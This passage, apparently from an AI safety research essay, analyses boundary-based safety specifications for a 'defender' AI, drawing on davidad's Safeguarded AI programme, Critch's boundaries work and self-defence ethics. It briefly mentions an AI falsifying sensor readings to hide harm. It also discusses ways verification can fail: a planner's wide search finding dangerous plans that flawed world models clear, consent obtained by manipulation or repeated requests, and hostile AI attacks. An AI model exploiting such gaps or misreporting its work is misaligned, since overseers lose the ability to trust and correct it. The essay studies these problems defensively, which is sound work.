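The time limit is meant to stop the AI from locking in its own arrangements permanently. Davidad suggests that the founding coalition might limit the top-level policy to some number of decades. A planner that is scored only on events before the deadline has less reason to gather power that would last beyond the deadline, but it also has no reason to leave things in good condition. If the repaired power stations all failed the day after the deadline, the plan would still get a perfect score, unless the specification also covered the stations'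 condition when the AI hands them back.

### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

The second step depends on what davidad calls the *deontic sufficiency hypothesis* ("deontic" means having to do with duties and prohibitions). It states that there is a set of features of finite histories in the world model, each with a value of 0 or less, that meets three conditions:

- Humans can understand the features.
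- We can be reasonably confident that if all of them are near 0, humanity will very probably survive with its future intact.
- Keeping all of them at 0 is feasible, with high probability, using technology within the reach of present science.

The hypothesis claims only that some such set exists, so another set might work if boundary violations did not. Davidad expects the right property to lie somewhere in the wide range between everything an idealised humanity would endorse and the bare rule "don't kill everyone". He also wants it to guarantee a minimum of good things, such as enough resources for everyone to keep their previous standard of living. He cites law as a precedent, saying it has reduced bad things by drawing increasingly formal lines around them.

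A commenter on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* doubted that any finite list of prohibitions could ensure humanity's survival. Davidad's hypothesis requires only a high probability of survival, but that does not settle whose conduct the list should cover.

### Whose crossings count

What happens in a history of the world depends on everyone in it. Write V(j → i; h) for party j's crossings of party i's boundary in history h. The natural way to turn this into one of davidad's features is

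fᵢ(h) = − Σⱼ V(j → i; h),

where the sum runs over everybody, including the defender D. A plan π satisfies the constraint on the whole world if

P( Σⱼ V(j → i; h) ≤ ε for every i | π ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here ε is a small tolerance for leaky skin and walls, and δ is the chance of failure that the designers accept. The constraint on the defender's own acts has only one term in place of the sum:

P( V(D → i; h) ≤ ε for every i | π ) ≥ 1 − δ.

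These two constraints match the caretaker's two instructions, to keep everyone out of the flats and to stay out himself. Doing nothing satisfies the own-acts constraint but violates the whole-world one, because people attack one another even without AI. To keep the total near zero, the defender would have to prevent pub fights as well as attacks by robot armies. It might do so by watching everyone all the time, and this might not count as a crossing, since surveillance mostly carries information out.

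For Davidad's hypothesis to hold, values near 0 must imply survival, and it must be feasible to keep the same features at 0. The first claim is plausible only if the features count everyone's crossings, since an AI built by somebody else might kill us. But the second is easy to believe only if they count the defender's crossings alone.

He noticed part of the difficulty. In a footnote, he calls the hypothesis a simplification and adds that for a fixed period after deployment, while the AI builds "planetary-scale infrastructure", only the counterfactual impact of its own actions on the features would count. One way to write this is

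E[ Σⱼ V(j → i; h) | π ] ≤ E[ Σⱼ V(j → i; h) | nothing ] + ε for every i,

where E is the average over possible histories and "nothing" means that the AI doesn't act. This is not quite the own-acts constraint. It makes the defender answer for crossings that it provokes others to commit, which seems right. It also gives the defender credit for crossings that it prevents, which it could spend on crossings of its own. Designers who didn't want this would have to remove the credit.

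When the initial period ends, the whole-world constraint presumably takes over. The infrastructure must then be able to limit everyone's boundary crossings, so a planner whose horizon includes both periods would build it for that purpose from the start.

Davidad's formula for a "night watchman" AI also covers the whole world. He proposed giving each citizen a score that falls as others violate their boundaries or as they fall short of basic resources, and making the AI's score the lowest of these. Many small harms therefore can't add up to outweigh a large one. But once one citizen has suffered badly, the AI can do anything less bad to everyone else without lowering its score.

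The own-acts constraint resembles Robert Nozick's theory of rights. *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes his opening claim that there are things "no person or group may do" to individuals without violating their rights. Nozick treated these rights as *side-constraints*, which limit what each agent may do in pursuit of any goal. Essential Scholars (2022) describes one person's rights as the boundary conditions of another's actions. These rights also restrain the state, so on this view a defender could not escape them by claiming to act for public safety.

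### What ARIA set out to build

When davidad turned his plan into a public research programme, he chose something close to the own-acts constraint. The original programme thesis, Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, describes a "gatekeeper", an AI whose job is to understand what another AI's actions would do and keep it within agreed limits. The gatekeeper would rely on a world model that humans have audited, a specification, and a proof that a small and trustworthy program can check. One example of a specification is

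P( someone comes to harm, and would not have if the AI had done nothing ) ≤ p.

Like Richens and colleagues' measure of harm, this compares the two courses of events case by case, so a rescue in one case doesn't cancel out a death in another.

Dalrymple also writes that, during the programme, specifications should focus on harm that comes "from within the system itself". The first applications would be tasks such as balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains and designing clinical trials, and defence against rogue AIs would come later. He had a strategic reason for starting with profitable tasks. In his simple game-theoretic model, rival developers could rationally agree not to use powerful AI without such safeguards if the work took less than 15 years and, in the meantime, earned more than 5 per cent of what unconstrained AI would earn.

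The programme had three parts: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning to produce AI systems that could pass the checks, and applications. ARIA has since dropped the machine-learning part. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad says every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that he had come to think ordinary commercial development would soon supply many of the abilities he had planned to pay for. When ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the selection process, davidad had already told colleagues that it would more likely than not choose no team.

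ARIA also cancelled a planned second phase on physical systems such as grids and moved the programme's main effort to cybersecurity, according to its web page, *Safeguarded AI*. The page explains that progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper restrains only the AI behind it, so it is less useful when anyone can get a powerful model without one.

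Nora Ammann has replaced davidad, who remains a technical adviser, as programme director. In the revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann explains that the programme has moved £18 million from machine learning to tools. She considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before and wants to make society more resilient instead. The tools part of the programme has committed all its money, and a call for work on verifying and attacking security-critical software closed on 1 July 2026. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

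Neither thesis proposes agent boundaries as a safety specification. The case-by-case limit on harm comes closest, and Ammann keeps a version of it that bounds the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. Both documents leave the definition of harm to the people who write each specification. Davidad's leading idea for a demonstration in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections now used by power grids, water systems and air traffic control. A firewall is one of Critch's examples of a boundary, so the programme might strengthen boundaries without ever defining them for an AI to respect.

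*Modularizing Reasoning about AI Capabilities via Abstract Dijkstra Monads*, by Omar, Ferris and Madhavapeddy, is not an ARIA document, but it proposes a way to impose an own-acts constraint in ordinary software. Its "operating system" for AI agents, called Bastion, has a policy for each agent and task that lists the commands the agent may use, such as reading some folders and changing others. A second AI, trained as an antagonist, can remove permissions for a particular task but cannot add any. A verified program then rejects anything the remaining permissions don't allow. In the paper's example, this would stop an AI working on conservation from altering sensor readings to hide the loss of habitat. Omar, Ferris and Madhavapeddy also hope to require proof, using a world model, that an action will avoid bad effects outside the computer. The folder restrictions are much closer to practical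 use, partly because computers already keep records of who may read or change which files, while no such records exist for people's minds and bodies.

### How much risk to allow

Each of the constraints above allows a small chance of failure. Without this allowance, the defender could not act at all. If it sends a repair crew to a power station, the van might hit a pedestrian, and if it sends a software update, there is a tiny chance the update switches off a ventilator. A strict ban on any chance of a boundary crossing would forbid both actions, along with nearly everything people do.

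Nozick faced the same problem with rights. Sobel's *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership* gives the example of planes, which impose a trivial risk on everyone they fly over. Nozick saw, Sobel writes, that very strong rights against even trivial risks would destroy the liberty that the rights exist to protect. *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem* makes the same point about lighting a fire, which would need the consent of everyone the smoke might reach. Nozick therefore adjusted his view to allow some risky acts, on condition that people compensate those they harm. Compensation is a reasonable rule for chimney smoke, but it is not much use when the risk is that a defender kills the people it would have to compensate.

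Another response is to ignore risks below some threshold. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that absolute prohibitions can give enough guidance under risk if we disregard sufficiently small chances of breaking them. But small chances add up. If each act has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a crossing, and the defender performs a million independent acts, the chance of at least one crossing is

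1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63.

A limit on the risk of each act can still allow a large total risk, because a fast AI system could perform a million acts in an afternoon. The limit also depends on what counts as one act. A planner could split an operation with a 1 per cent risk into 10,000 steps with a risk of one in a million each, and each step would be within the limit.

Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raise a related problem. A skier is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. Killing him is permissible if he is doing it on purpose and forbidden if he is innocent, and nobody knows which. Suppose we may shoot if we are at least 95 per cent sure of his guilt. Now suppose that there are two skiers on separate slopes, each threatening a different group, and we are independently 96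 per cent sure that each is guilty. The rule lets us shoot each skier considered alone. But the chance that both are guilty is only about 92 per cent, so the rule seems to forbid shooting both.

*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008) defends deontology against the problem, and its title suggests that an answer may lie in individualism. An individualist can say that the prohibition protects each skier separately. Each is owed 95 per cent certainty about his own guilt, and neither has grounds to complain about the evidence against the other. On this view, the probability for the pair has no moral significance of its own.

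This is a fair answer for two skiers, but I-by-I reasoning has uncomfortable results at the scale where a defender would work. If the defender disables 100 suspected attackers and is 96 per cent sure of each, the chance that at least one is innocent is about 98 per cent. If it exposes each of eight billion people to a one-in-a-million risk, it should expect about 8,000 crossings. Most of us accept a risk that small every day, but no government would approve the plan without knowing the total.

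Davidad's architecture handles accumulated risk better than a limit on each act, because the checker proves a bound for a whole policy over its whole time horizon. Splitting the plan into smaller steps therefore doesn't get around the limit. For a total risk of one in 10,000 over a million acts, each act could have a risk of about one in ten billion. But the limit resets with each new plan. If a coalition approved a plan every month and allowed each a risk of one in a thousand, the chance of at least one failure within ten years would be about 11 per cent. Somebody would have to track the total risk across plans, and across defenders if there were more than one.

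### Removing the reason to interfere

A different method changes what the AI has a reason to do, without changing the probabilities. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines an agent as having an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if it can affect its own score through that variable. On a causal diagram, this requires a path of arrows from the agent's action through the variable to the agent's score. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes cutting that path.

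They apply this to what they call *delicate* parts of the world, which are easy to manipulate and for which nobody can write down a good target. A person's political beliefs are an example. Most people would not trust a designer to specify the right beliefs, but they can agree that an AI shouldn't change beliefs as a means to something else. The method scores an action a by

U(a, Z under ā),

where U is the usual score, Z is the delicate part of the world, and ā is a default action. The agent gets the usual score for what it does, calculated as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under the default. Changing Z therefore earns it nothing.

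In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is worth 1 point. The short path is worth 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push her into the river. An ordinary agent pushes her and collects 10 points. The agent with the new objective calculates its score as if she were still on the path, so the short path counts as blocked and it takes the long one. If she has fallen into the river for some other reason, it takes the short path. The agent therefore responds to where she is but has no reason to move her.

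For the boundaries proposal, the obvious choice for Z is the inside of every protected party. A defender with this objective would have no reason to sedate a city to make it easier to guard, or to talk voters out of objecting to its methods. This improves on a limit on infiltration alone, which a defender could evade through constant sedation.

Farquhar and colleagues' method does not replace a limit on crossings, however, because the agent can still do harm as a side effect. They acknowledge that it is safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. They tested the method on a simulated system that recommends articles to ten types of user. It slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, with little loss of accuracy. The simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed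 their tastes. Human bodies are not stable in this sense either, since an AI that blocked the sun to collect energy would kill people without aiming at them.

A defender also gets no credit for keeping people alive if the score treats everyone's insides as they would have been had the defender taken the default action. A rescue would score the same as a failed rescue. Designers would have to reward something else, such as the number of attacking programs the defender disables, and then the insides of those programs could not be on the delicate list. Somebody would therefore have to decide who counts as a bystander before the method could protect bystanders from being used as tools.

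### When the world model is wrong

All of these guarantees hold inside the model. Davidad's main precaution is to use a large set of models instead of one, and to accept a plan only if it passes in the worst of them:

max over m in M of P( crossing | π, m ) ≤ δ.

If one model in the set M gives a plan a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone and another gives it one in a hundred, the checker uses one in a hundred. According to a commenter who summarised the approach, the central hope is that whatever trick a dangerous AI hides in its proposal, at least one model in the set will expose it. The set must also be small enough for useful plans to pass. The same commenter wrote that much of the work is finding a set that meets both conditions, that a small example should be possible, and that davidad agreed and had such an example on his list of things to demonstrate.

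If reality lies outside the set, the proof gives no protection. If the designers put the chance of this at η, they can conclude only that the probability of a crossing is at most δ + η. With a proven bound of one in a million and a 1 per cent chance that the models all leave out something important, almost all the risk comes from the 1 per cent. Tightening the proven bound a thousandfold would hardly change it. Ammann makes a similar point about verification in general, arguing that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions, which humans must then audit carefully.

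Such errors can also make many actions unsafe together. If the models wrongly leave out a link between the grid and a type of ventilator, every action that uses the link is dangerous, and additional proofs that share the mistake don't make those actions any safer.

The search for a plan makes this worse. Suppose the models wrongly clear one dangerous plan in a thousand. If a human proposes a single dangerous plan, the models will probably catch it. If a planner tries 10,000 dangerous plans, about ten will pass, and the planner may rank these above safe plans because they complete the task by means that safe plans can't use. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since a wide search for high scores is enough.

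Path-specific objectives depend on the model in a similar way. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, beyond a single time step, experiments cannot in general determine how much of an effect travels along each path, so the modeller has to assume this or work it out in a simulation. The objective also depends on which variables the modeller lists as delicate. If the modeller treats the night clerk's notebook as part of the environment rather than part of her inside, the objective won't remove any incentive a defender has to rewrite it.

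Davidad expects that if one of his hypotheses is false, people will find out before deployment, so that the project is "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is plausible for some failures. For example, engineers will notice if nobody can build an accurate model of the grid. But if the model is missing a link that has never mattered in any past data, they will have no evidence of the error, and the proofs will still go through.

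The programme handles errors that appear later by comparing the model with incoming observations and switching to a backup controller when they disagree. This is standard good practice for a power station, because engineers usually know a safe state to return to. A defender under the own-acts constraint can also reach a safe state by stopping. Under the whole-world constraint, however, stopping may let the hostile system win, so the defender has no safe state when its model fails.

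That moment is also fairly likely to come during an attack. Dalrymple said good early applications would involve systems that scientists already understand well and can measure in enough detail, and that are predictable in principle. A power grid mostly meets these criteria, but a contest with a hostile AI doesn't, because the opponent can study the defender's model and choose whatever the model handles worst.

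## How consent makes a crossing permissible

Surgery is the obvious exception to a rule against crossing boundaries. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, davidad uses it to show why a protector of boundaries must be able to recognise consent. His test for a crossing doesn't take consent into account, because a scalpel disturbs a patient's insides just as much whether she consented or was kidnapped. Consent therefore needs a separate condition, applied after the test detects a crossing.

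### Two paramecia

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch describes a condition under which crossing a boundary doesn't violate it. In the example, two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, must each open their membrane to exchange DNA. Alex's decision rule leads it to open. If Alex opens in a way that lets Bailey's own decision rule keep operating, and that rule leads Bailey to open too, the DNA crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it. If Alex punctured Bailey's membrane instead, the same DNA might get in, but this would be a violation.

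Critch states the condition only in words. In his notation, let r be a party's decision rule and let "open" be one of the values that its active boundary A can take. A crossing that starts at time t is not a violation if

- infiltration has stayed small up to t, so that r still describes the party, and
- A became "open" because r produced that value from the party's own V, A and P.

The consent condition can apply only to the opening of the boundary, not to what follows. During surgery, for example, infiltration is high, so no decision rule describes the patient well, and under anaesthesia she decides nothing. Her decision rule has to be intact when she agrees to the surgery, and it should describe her again when she wakes up.

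It also has to be the rule she had before anyone interfered with her. Otherwise, an attacker could take over a server, and an observer could fit a new rule under which the server "decides" to admit whatever the attacker sends.

### What a boundary protocol would have to settle

*Apply to the Conceptual Boundaries Workshop for AI Safety* (Lakin, 2023), written before the first workshop, lists the formal definition of a boundary protocol as an open question. It describes a protocol as the conditions under which violations, which are banned by default, are allowed. In February 2024, Davidad did not see how to supply the mathematics. The idea was still informal in the Topos Institute write-up of the April workshop, which compares it to giving a party, where the host decides who comes and when the party ends.

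At a minimum, a protocol would have to specify who may open a boundary, for what purpose and for how long, and how they can withdraw permission. An example from Critch shows why purpose matters. A householder lets an electrician in to repair a thermostat, and the electrician rigs it to send messages from the householder's email account. This goes far beyond what the householder agreed to, but a list of objects the electrician may touch would not have prevented it, because he touched only electrical equipment.

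Whether a person can withdraw consent depends on how much damage the crossing can do. After talking to Critch about protocols, Lakin distinguished violating a boundary from dissolving it. Injecting someone with harmless salt water against her will violates her boundary, but injecting her with a deadly poison destroys her capacity to have one. She can withdraw consent only while she still has a boundary to close, so a protocol should require much stronger evidence of consent before a crossing that might dissolve the boundary.

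Researchers working on AI agents have since proposed some of the parts. *Anumati* (2026) defines a consent record for a software agent that calls on another agent. The record has an entry for every clause of a policy, a decision to accept, reject or accept conditionally, and an expiry, which can be a date or an event such as a change in capabilities. Expiry on a change in capabilities would suit a defender, because an owner who admitted it when it could only read her files has not agreed to a later version that can rewrite them. But the calling agent does the accepting, and its agreement to a policy is different from an owner's permission to enter, so a defender would also need a record of the owner's decision.

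Withdrawing consent in software is harder than recording it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that after a user withdraws consent, one agent may keep acting as if it were still in effect, and others may already have stored the user's data. For example, an assistant trying to book a table might give its user's address to a restaurant that turns out to be full. If the user then tells the assistant to stop, the restaurant still has the address.

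*Collective Counterfactual Planning* (2026) is closer to the mathematics that davidad wanted. It gives each agent j a score I for how well the agent can interpret a proposed change, and the agent consents only if the score reaches a threshold τ. In the version with "audited" consent, the agent judges the total change so far:

I_j(D + λu) ≥ τ_j,

where D is the change that has already happened, u is the direction of the next step and λ is its size. This makes it harder for a planner to lead someone through many small, intelligible steps to a result that she can't make sense of.

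This model treats understanding a change as enough for consenting to it, but a householder can understand a burglar's plan without consenting to it. The model also gives a change and its exact reverse the same score, so an agent that consents to giving money would equally consent to taking it. A step requires consent only from the agents whose participation it needs, so an AI that can do more by itself has to ask fewer people, and a sufficiently powerful defender would not need anyone's consent.

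### Consent obtained by manipulation

Consent obtained by manipulation can easily satisfy Critch's condition. Suppose a surgeon who is paid per operation tells a healthy woman that she has a tumour, and she thinks it over and signs the consent form. Everything that influenced her came through her eyes and ears, and her own decision rule produced the signature. Persuasion can do harm without crossing a boundary, but here it also makes the surgery, which does cross one, permissible under the condition.

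According to *The Axiom of Consent* (2026), a record of authorisation doesn't show that the person was informed, competent and free from coercion, that she could change her mind, or that she had acceptable options. The paper doesn't include these requirements in its mathematics. For one of them, Critch proposes in *Acausal normalcy* (2023) that if someone opens her mind to you, the beliefs you put there should be true and helpful. One could add this norm to the condition by requiring that r would also produce "open" if P included an accurate account of the purpose and the risks, a test the healthy woman's signature would fail.

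A defender could still get consent by asking often enough. An owner with an independent 10 per cent chance of agreeing to each request has about an 88 per cent chance of agreeing at least once in 20 requests. A protocol therefore has to let a refusal stand. Designers could also limit how often agents ask, as *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* mentions, but each request would then have to cover more.

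Threats can also obtain consent without changing how a person makes decisions. Critch's bargaining proposal suggests counting consent only if the party asking for it would leave the other's boundaries alone after a refusal. A gang that threatens to break a man's windows fails this test, while a defender that offers to help him against the gang passes. But the defender would also pass if it waited until he was desperate and then asked for permanent access to his house. The protocol would have to limit the defender's requests to what the rescue requires.

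### People who cannot answer

If Critch's condition had no exceptions, vaccinating a baby would be a violation, because no decision by the baby opens the boundary. A reader of Critch's definition asked whether a child has full boundaries at 10, 15 or 20, and what happens to the boundaries of a dying person who loses agency over several years. The definition allows boundaries to be approximate, but it sets no standard for how well a decision rule must work before its output counts as consent.

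One solution is to ask in advance, as surgeons do. This satisfies the condition, since the patient's decision rule is intact when she signs, but *The Axiom of Consent* cautions that a delegation may persist after the authorisation behind it has lapsed. If a woman with dementia resists treatment she agreed to ten years ago, her earlier decision rule conflicts with her present one. Another solution is to let someone else decide, such as a parent. The protocol then has to specify whose decision rule can permit crossing whose boundary, because the definition of a boundary doesn't determine this.

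A defender with a detailed world model could predict what a person would have said instead of asking. This may be the best anyone can do for an unconscious stranger, but it is dangerous when the person is awake and can be asked. In his dialogue with davidad, Lakin says that other people are sovereign from your perspective only to the extent that you lack information about their internal state. He thinks the boundaries abstraction would stop working if you could scan and simulate someone's brain. A defender that could do this would never need to ask for consent, and it could also search for the exact words that would make the person say yes.

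Davidad had just suggested a possible answer, though he said he had not thought much about it. Designers could use boundaries to identify the humans in a world model, then define a cooperative game in which those humans count as players. They would count as players even if the AI could predict them so well that it would more naturally treat them as "NPCs", the scripted characters in a video game. The AI would then have to wait for a person's reply even if it already knew what the person would say.

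### When one person's consent exposes another

If a tenant invites a defender into a shared flat, the defender is also able to look through her flatmate's belongings. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* raises the same problem for software. An agent's actions can affect people who have never dealt with it, and the paper asks whose consent governs those effects.

The natural rule is to require consent from everyone whose boundary the act would cross, which gives each of them a veto. If a company's server holds the private records of 500 customers, and each has an independent 99 per cent chance of agreeing to a search, the chance that all 500 agree is less than 1 per cent. A majority vote would avoid the deadlock, but it would let 251 customers expose the records of the other 249. It is often better to narrow the crossing, for example by letting the defender remove a hostile program without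 reading the records.

Critch's definition gives boundaries to groups as well as individuals, but a group's consent can't automatically count as its members' consent. If a government invited an AI defender to search every home in the country, the opening would result from the state's decision rule and not from the residents' own.

### Whether other agents would respect consent

Critch suspects that respect for boundaries is more than a human preference. He conjectures that when fairly arbitrary kinds of living systems form colonies, standard protocols for respecting boundaries tend to emerge. He calls this speculation but adds, "I think there's a theorem here." He proposes that boundaries are a *Schelling point*, an answer that parties can settle on without talking because it stands out to all of them. Very different agents can understand mutual information and causation more easily than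 they can share a taste for a particular kind of music.

*Acausal normalcy* extends the conjecture to civilisations that never meet and can only reason about one another. In it, Critch defines respecting a boundary as approaching it in ways that depend on the consent of those on the other side. He doesn't expect AI systems to discover and follow such norms automatically.

People can recognise a boundary without respecting it. *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms* uses poker to explain why they might respect it. Some players trick others into revealing information, for example by pretending to match a bet without putting in all the money. Honest players leave tables where this happens for better ones, so tables with good norms do better over time. The post compares this to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which cheating benefits a player in any single round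 but lasting cooperation is better for both players.

This is an analogy, not a proof, and it depends on being able to leave. People who share a planet with a much stronger AI have nowhere else to go. A reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* similarly noted that agents with less to fear from others have less reason to be nice to them, and that humans might not be "advanced" enough to count. The reviewer found it somewhat plausible that boundaries play a key role, but thought Critch had produced little compelling mathematics to support the idea.

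A commenter on *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* raised a different problem, which is that civilisations might agree that stealing from their own group is bad but stealing from outsiders is good. If powerful AIs reached the same kind of agreement about crossing boundaries, the agreement would protect them from one another but leave humans unprotected.

Critch hopes for a bargaining fallback that everyone could be viewed as having accepted. Cederborg objects with an example of two people who each consider the other a heretic and believe that heretics must suffer as much as possible. Each rejects any arrangement that spares the other, and both reject punishing everyone because they would suffer too. No fallback is acceptable to both, so two such people among billions are enough to rule out unanimous agreement. A veil of ignorance doesn't help unless it replaces their moral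 views.

This defeats the hope of a fallback that everyone accepts, but it weakens Critch's conjecture less, because the conjecture is about what tends to emerge among many kinds of agents. Nash's formula also needs only a fixed fallback, whether or not both parties approve of it. Designers could fix it at "nobody tortures anybody" even if both fanatics objected. This would impose boundaries on people who had not agreed to them, so the designers would have to defend the rule on moral grounds.

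### Inviting the defender in

Consent gives a defender one fairly clear way to enter a system that someone else has invaded. If a hostile program has taken over a hospital's computers, the hospital can ask the defender to remove it. Because the hospital asked, the defender crosses its boundary without violating it. The hospital can also limit which machines the defender enters and decide when it must leave.

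But the invitation has to come from the hospital, and the hostile program may control the hospital's email. The program could forge a refusal to keep the defender out, or an invitation to lure the defender into a trap. The hospital would do better to give conditional permission before any attack, or to confirm permission through a channel the program doesn't control, such as a visit from a known member of staff. Neither method helps with owners who refuse or can't be reached.

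The hospital's consent covers only its own boundary, and the hostile program has not agreed to anything. If the program counts as a protected party, the defender may enter the hospital's computers but has no permission to shut the program down.

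## Rules that would permit force against a hostile system

Suppose a hostile AI runs on its own computers in an empty building and is about to stop a woman's pacemaker over the internet. The defender could prevent this by breaking into those computers and halting the program. A strict ban on crossing boundaries forbids this, because a capable hostile AI has a boundary under Critch's definition, just as the woman does. Almost anyone would want the defender to act, and doing so would harm no innocent third party.

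Five rules would let the defender act. Let D be the defender, H the hostile system and v the victim. V(j → i | a) is the expected extent to which party j crosses party i's boundary if the defender takes action a, and ε is the small amount of crossing tolerated because boundaries such as skin and walls leak.

### Exempting machines

The easiest change is to shorten the list of protected parties. If M is the set of all humans, or of all moral patients, the defender must keep

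V(D → i | a) ≤ ε for every i in M

and may do as it likes to anything outside M. It can halt the attacker, delete it or melt its processors.

This means the designers need not ask whether the attacker understood what it was doing or whether a gentler response would have worked, just as a hiker needs no justification for knocking aside a falling rock. If nobody has reason to think the attacker is conscious, the case may raise no further ethical questions.

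But the rule exempts all machines, hostile or not, so the defender may destroy a harmless translation program, or a defender that another country has built, as freely as it destroys the attacker. People who depend on those systems are protected only by their own boundaries, and the crossing test misses many of the ways losing a machine can ruin someone. The exemption also doesn't help against human attackers, since M includes them. If some AI systems turn out to be moral patients, M has to include them too, and the attacker may well be one of them.

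### Forfeiture

On the usual view of self-defence, an attacker loses some of his right against harm by attacking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) distinguishes this from a *lesser-evil* justification, which requires the good achieved to be much greater than the harm. If a bystander turns a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, the one keeps his right not to be killed, but the bystander overrides it to save the five. Many people think the victim's side is then owed compensation. A lesser-evil justification can't support killing a jealous murderer to save his one victim, because that saves only one life by taking another. Killing him is justified because he is *liable* to the harm, meaning that he has no right against it and no grounds for complaint.

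A forfeiture rule would let the defender use force against H under three conditions:

1. H threatens to cross the boundary of v, so that V(H → v | nothing) > ε, and v is not liable to this herself. H must also meet whatever test of responsibility the designers choose.
2. The force is necessary. No available act protects v about as well while doing less harm, where harm to H counts for less because H is liable.
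3. The force is proportionate: V(D → H | a) ≤ k × V(H → v | nothing), where k is the most that an attacker may suffer, as a multiple of what it threatens.

Everyone else keeps full protection. The first condition requires that v not be liable. Otherwise, H could describe the defender's intervention as an attack and claim self-defence.

Philosophers disagree most about what makes an attacker liable. In a case from Robert Nozick, the wind blows a woman down a well towards a man trapped at the bottom. She will crush him and survive unless he vaporises her with a ray gun. Judith Jarvis Thomson thinks he may fire. The woman has no right to kill him, so she will violate his right not to be killed if she lands on him, even though she isn't doing anything. Jeff McMahan thinks that people are liable only for threats for which they are morally responsible, so the falling woman keeps her rights. He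 does consider a careful driver liable if her car goes out of control, because she chose to do something she knew was risky. Jonathan Quong also requires responsibility, but adds that the person must have treated the victim as lacking a right that he has, which excludes the careful driver. Quong separately allows people to give their own lives extra weight, so the man in the well may fire although the woman has forfeited no rights.

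A hostile AI might be more like the falling woman than the murderer. Michael Otsuka, who also bases liability on responsibility, holds that someone is liable only if she is of sound mind, in control of her actions and aware of the danger. An AI that acquired a harmful goal through a training error may be in control and know that people will die, but it is hard to say whether its mind is sound. If it isn't responsible, it has forfeited nothing on McMahan's or Quong's account. Quong would still permit its victim to favour her own life, but that permission covers only people defending themselves or those close to them, and the defender is a stranger to both sides. Designers who want forfeiture to cover such an AI would therefore need something like Thomson's account.

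Thomson's account has its own problem. Somebody who maliciously blocks a victim's escape from a fire is surely liable, so if agency doesn't matter, somebody who blocks it innocently is liable too. Thomson denies this. A defender that followed her account consistently might treat a harmless program in its way as an attacker.

The necessity condition is easier to meet when the attacker is software. The defender can often halt the program and keep a copy of its memory, so that someone can restart it if the defender was wrong. This is closer to locking up a burglar than to killing him. Necessity also depends on how likely each option is to work. Killing an attacker seems necessary if it has a 0.9 chance of saving the victim and breaking his arm has a 0.1 chance, but perhaps not if breaking his arm has a 0.7 chance.

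It is less clear whether an attacker keeps any right against a defender that uses more force than it needs. Ferzan (2016), in *Forfeiture and Self-Defense*, treats necessity and proportion as limits on forfeiture, so an attacker never loses its right against excessive force. Steinhoff (2015), in *Self-Defense and the Necessity Condition*, argues that innocent aggressors lose only their right against necessary force, while culpable ones also lose some rights against unnecessary force. He also denies that forfeiture is enough to make self-defence permissible. If Ferzan is right, a defender that uses excessive force wrongs even a culpable attacker, which may then have grounds to resist.

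Proportion rules out killing someone to avoid a slap, but it doesn't obviously limit how many attackers the defender may stop. Frances Kamm compares the harm to each wrongdoer separately with the wrong to be avoided. On her view, if H runs as 10,000 copies, all taking part in the attack, the defender may halt every copy to save one woman. Many philosophers find it hard to accept that there is no upper limit for human attackers, especially if they are not fully to blame. The worry is weaker for copies the defender can pause and store.

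Forfeiture's main weakness is that the defender has to judge all of this, perhaps within milliseconds. McMahan imagines a murderer's innocent twin whose car breaks down near a house. The homeowner has seen the murderer on the news, mistakes the twin for him and takes aim. She isn't to blame, but on McMahan's account she is now liable, so the twin may shoot her. A defender that attacked a harmless system by mistake could become liable in the same way, and other defenders could then use force against it.

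### A shield for the victim

The defender could instead protect the victim without touching the attacker. It would act only on v's own boundary, as far as v consents, and keep

V(D → i | a) ≤ ε for every i other than v, including H.

In the pacemaker case, it could repair the device's software or disconnect it from the internet.

Lakin's three conditions for a crossing show how much this leaves out. In *Protecting agent boundaries*, his example is a cat stabbed by a sword, and the threat, the collision and the failed defence each suggest their own precautions:

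- People can reduce threats by restricting access to weapons.
- They can prevent collisions by keeping threats at a distance, predicting crimes or promising retaliation.
- They can strengthen the victim with vaccines, encryption or an AI assistant that checks contracts.

The shield rule lets the defender use only the last group. When Lakin applied the list to AI, he left out the first two as "obvious/boring", but those are where a defender would need to use force, and he sets no limits on it.

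The rule's main advantage is that mistakes do little harm. The defender doesn't need to know whether the attacker is conscious, responsible or even real, because a mistake only gives someone protection she didn't need, such as a lock on her door.

One commenter worried that people would use the defences to strike inside someone else's boundary, as has happened with nearly all weapons. Lakin shared the worry. He thought encryption was an exception but was unsure whether any physical defence was. An armed drone that guards one roof can be sent to attack another, so the rule would have to limit the defender's equipment as well as where the defender acts.

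A shield may also fail. Lakin wrote that physical defence seems to have the advantage when enough of society cooperates, but someone disputed this in a reply. A thick shell is the easiest protection to certify, but only up to a given energy, and a stronger blow strips it away. The person who replied thought that only mutually assured destruction could last, with each side deterred by the other's ability to destroy it. The shield rule forbids this because it doesn't allow retaliation. And if the defender can't touch the attacker, the attacker can keep trying. If a shield has a 99 per cent chance of blocking each attempt, independently of the others, it has a more than 99 per cent chance of failing at least once in 500 attempts.

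### Minimising crossings

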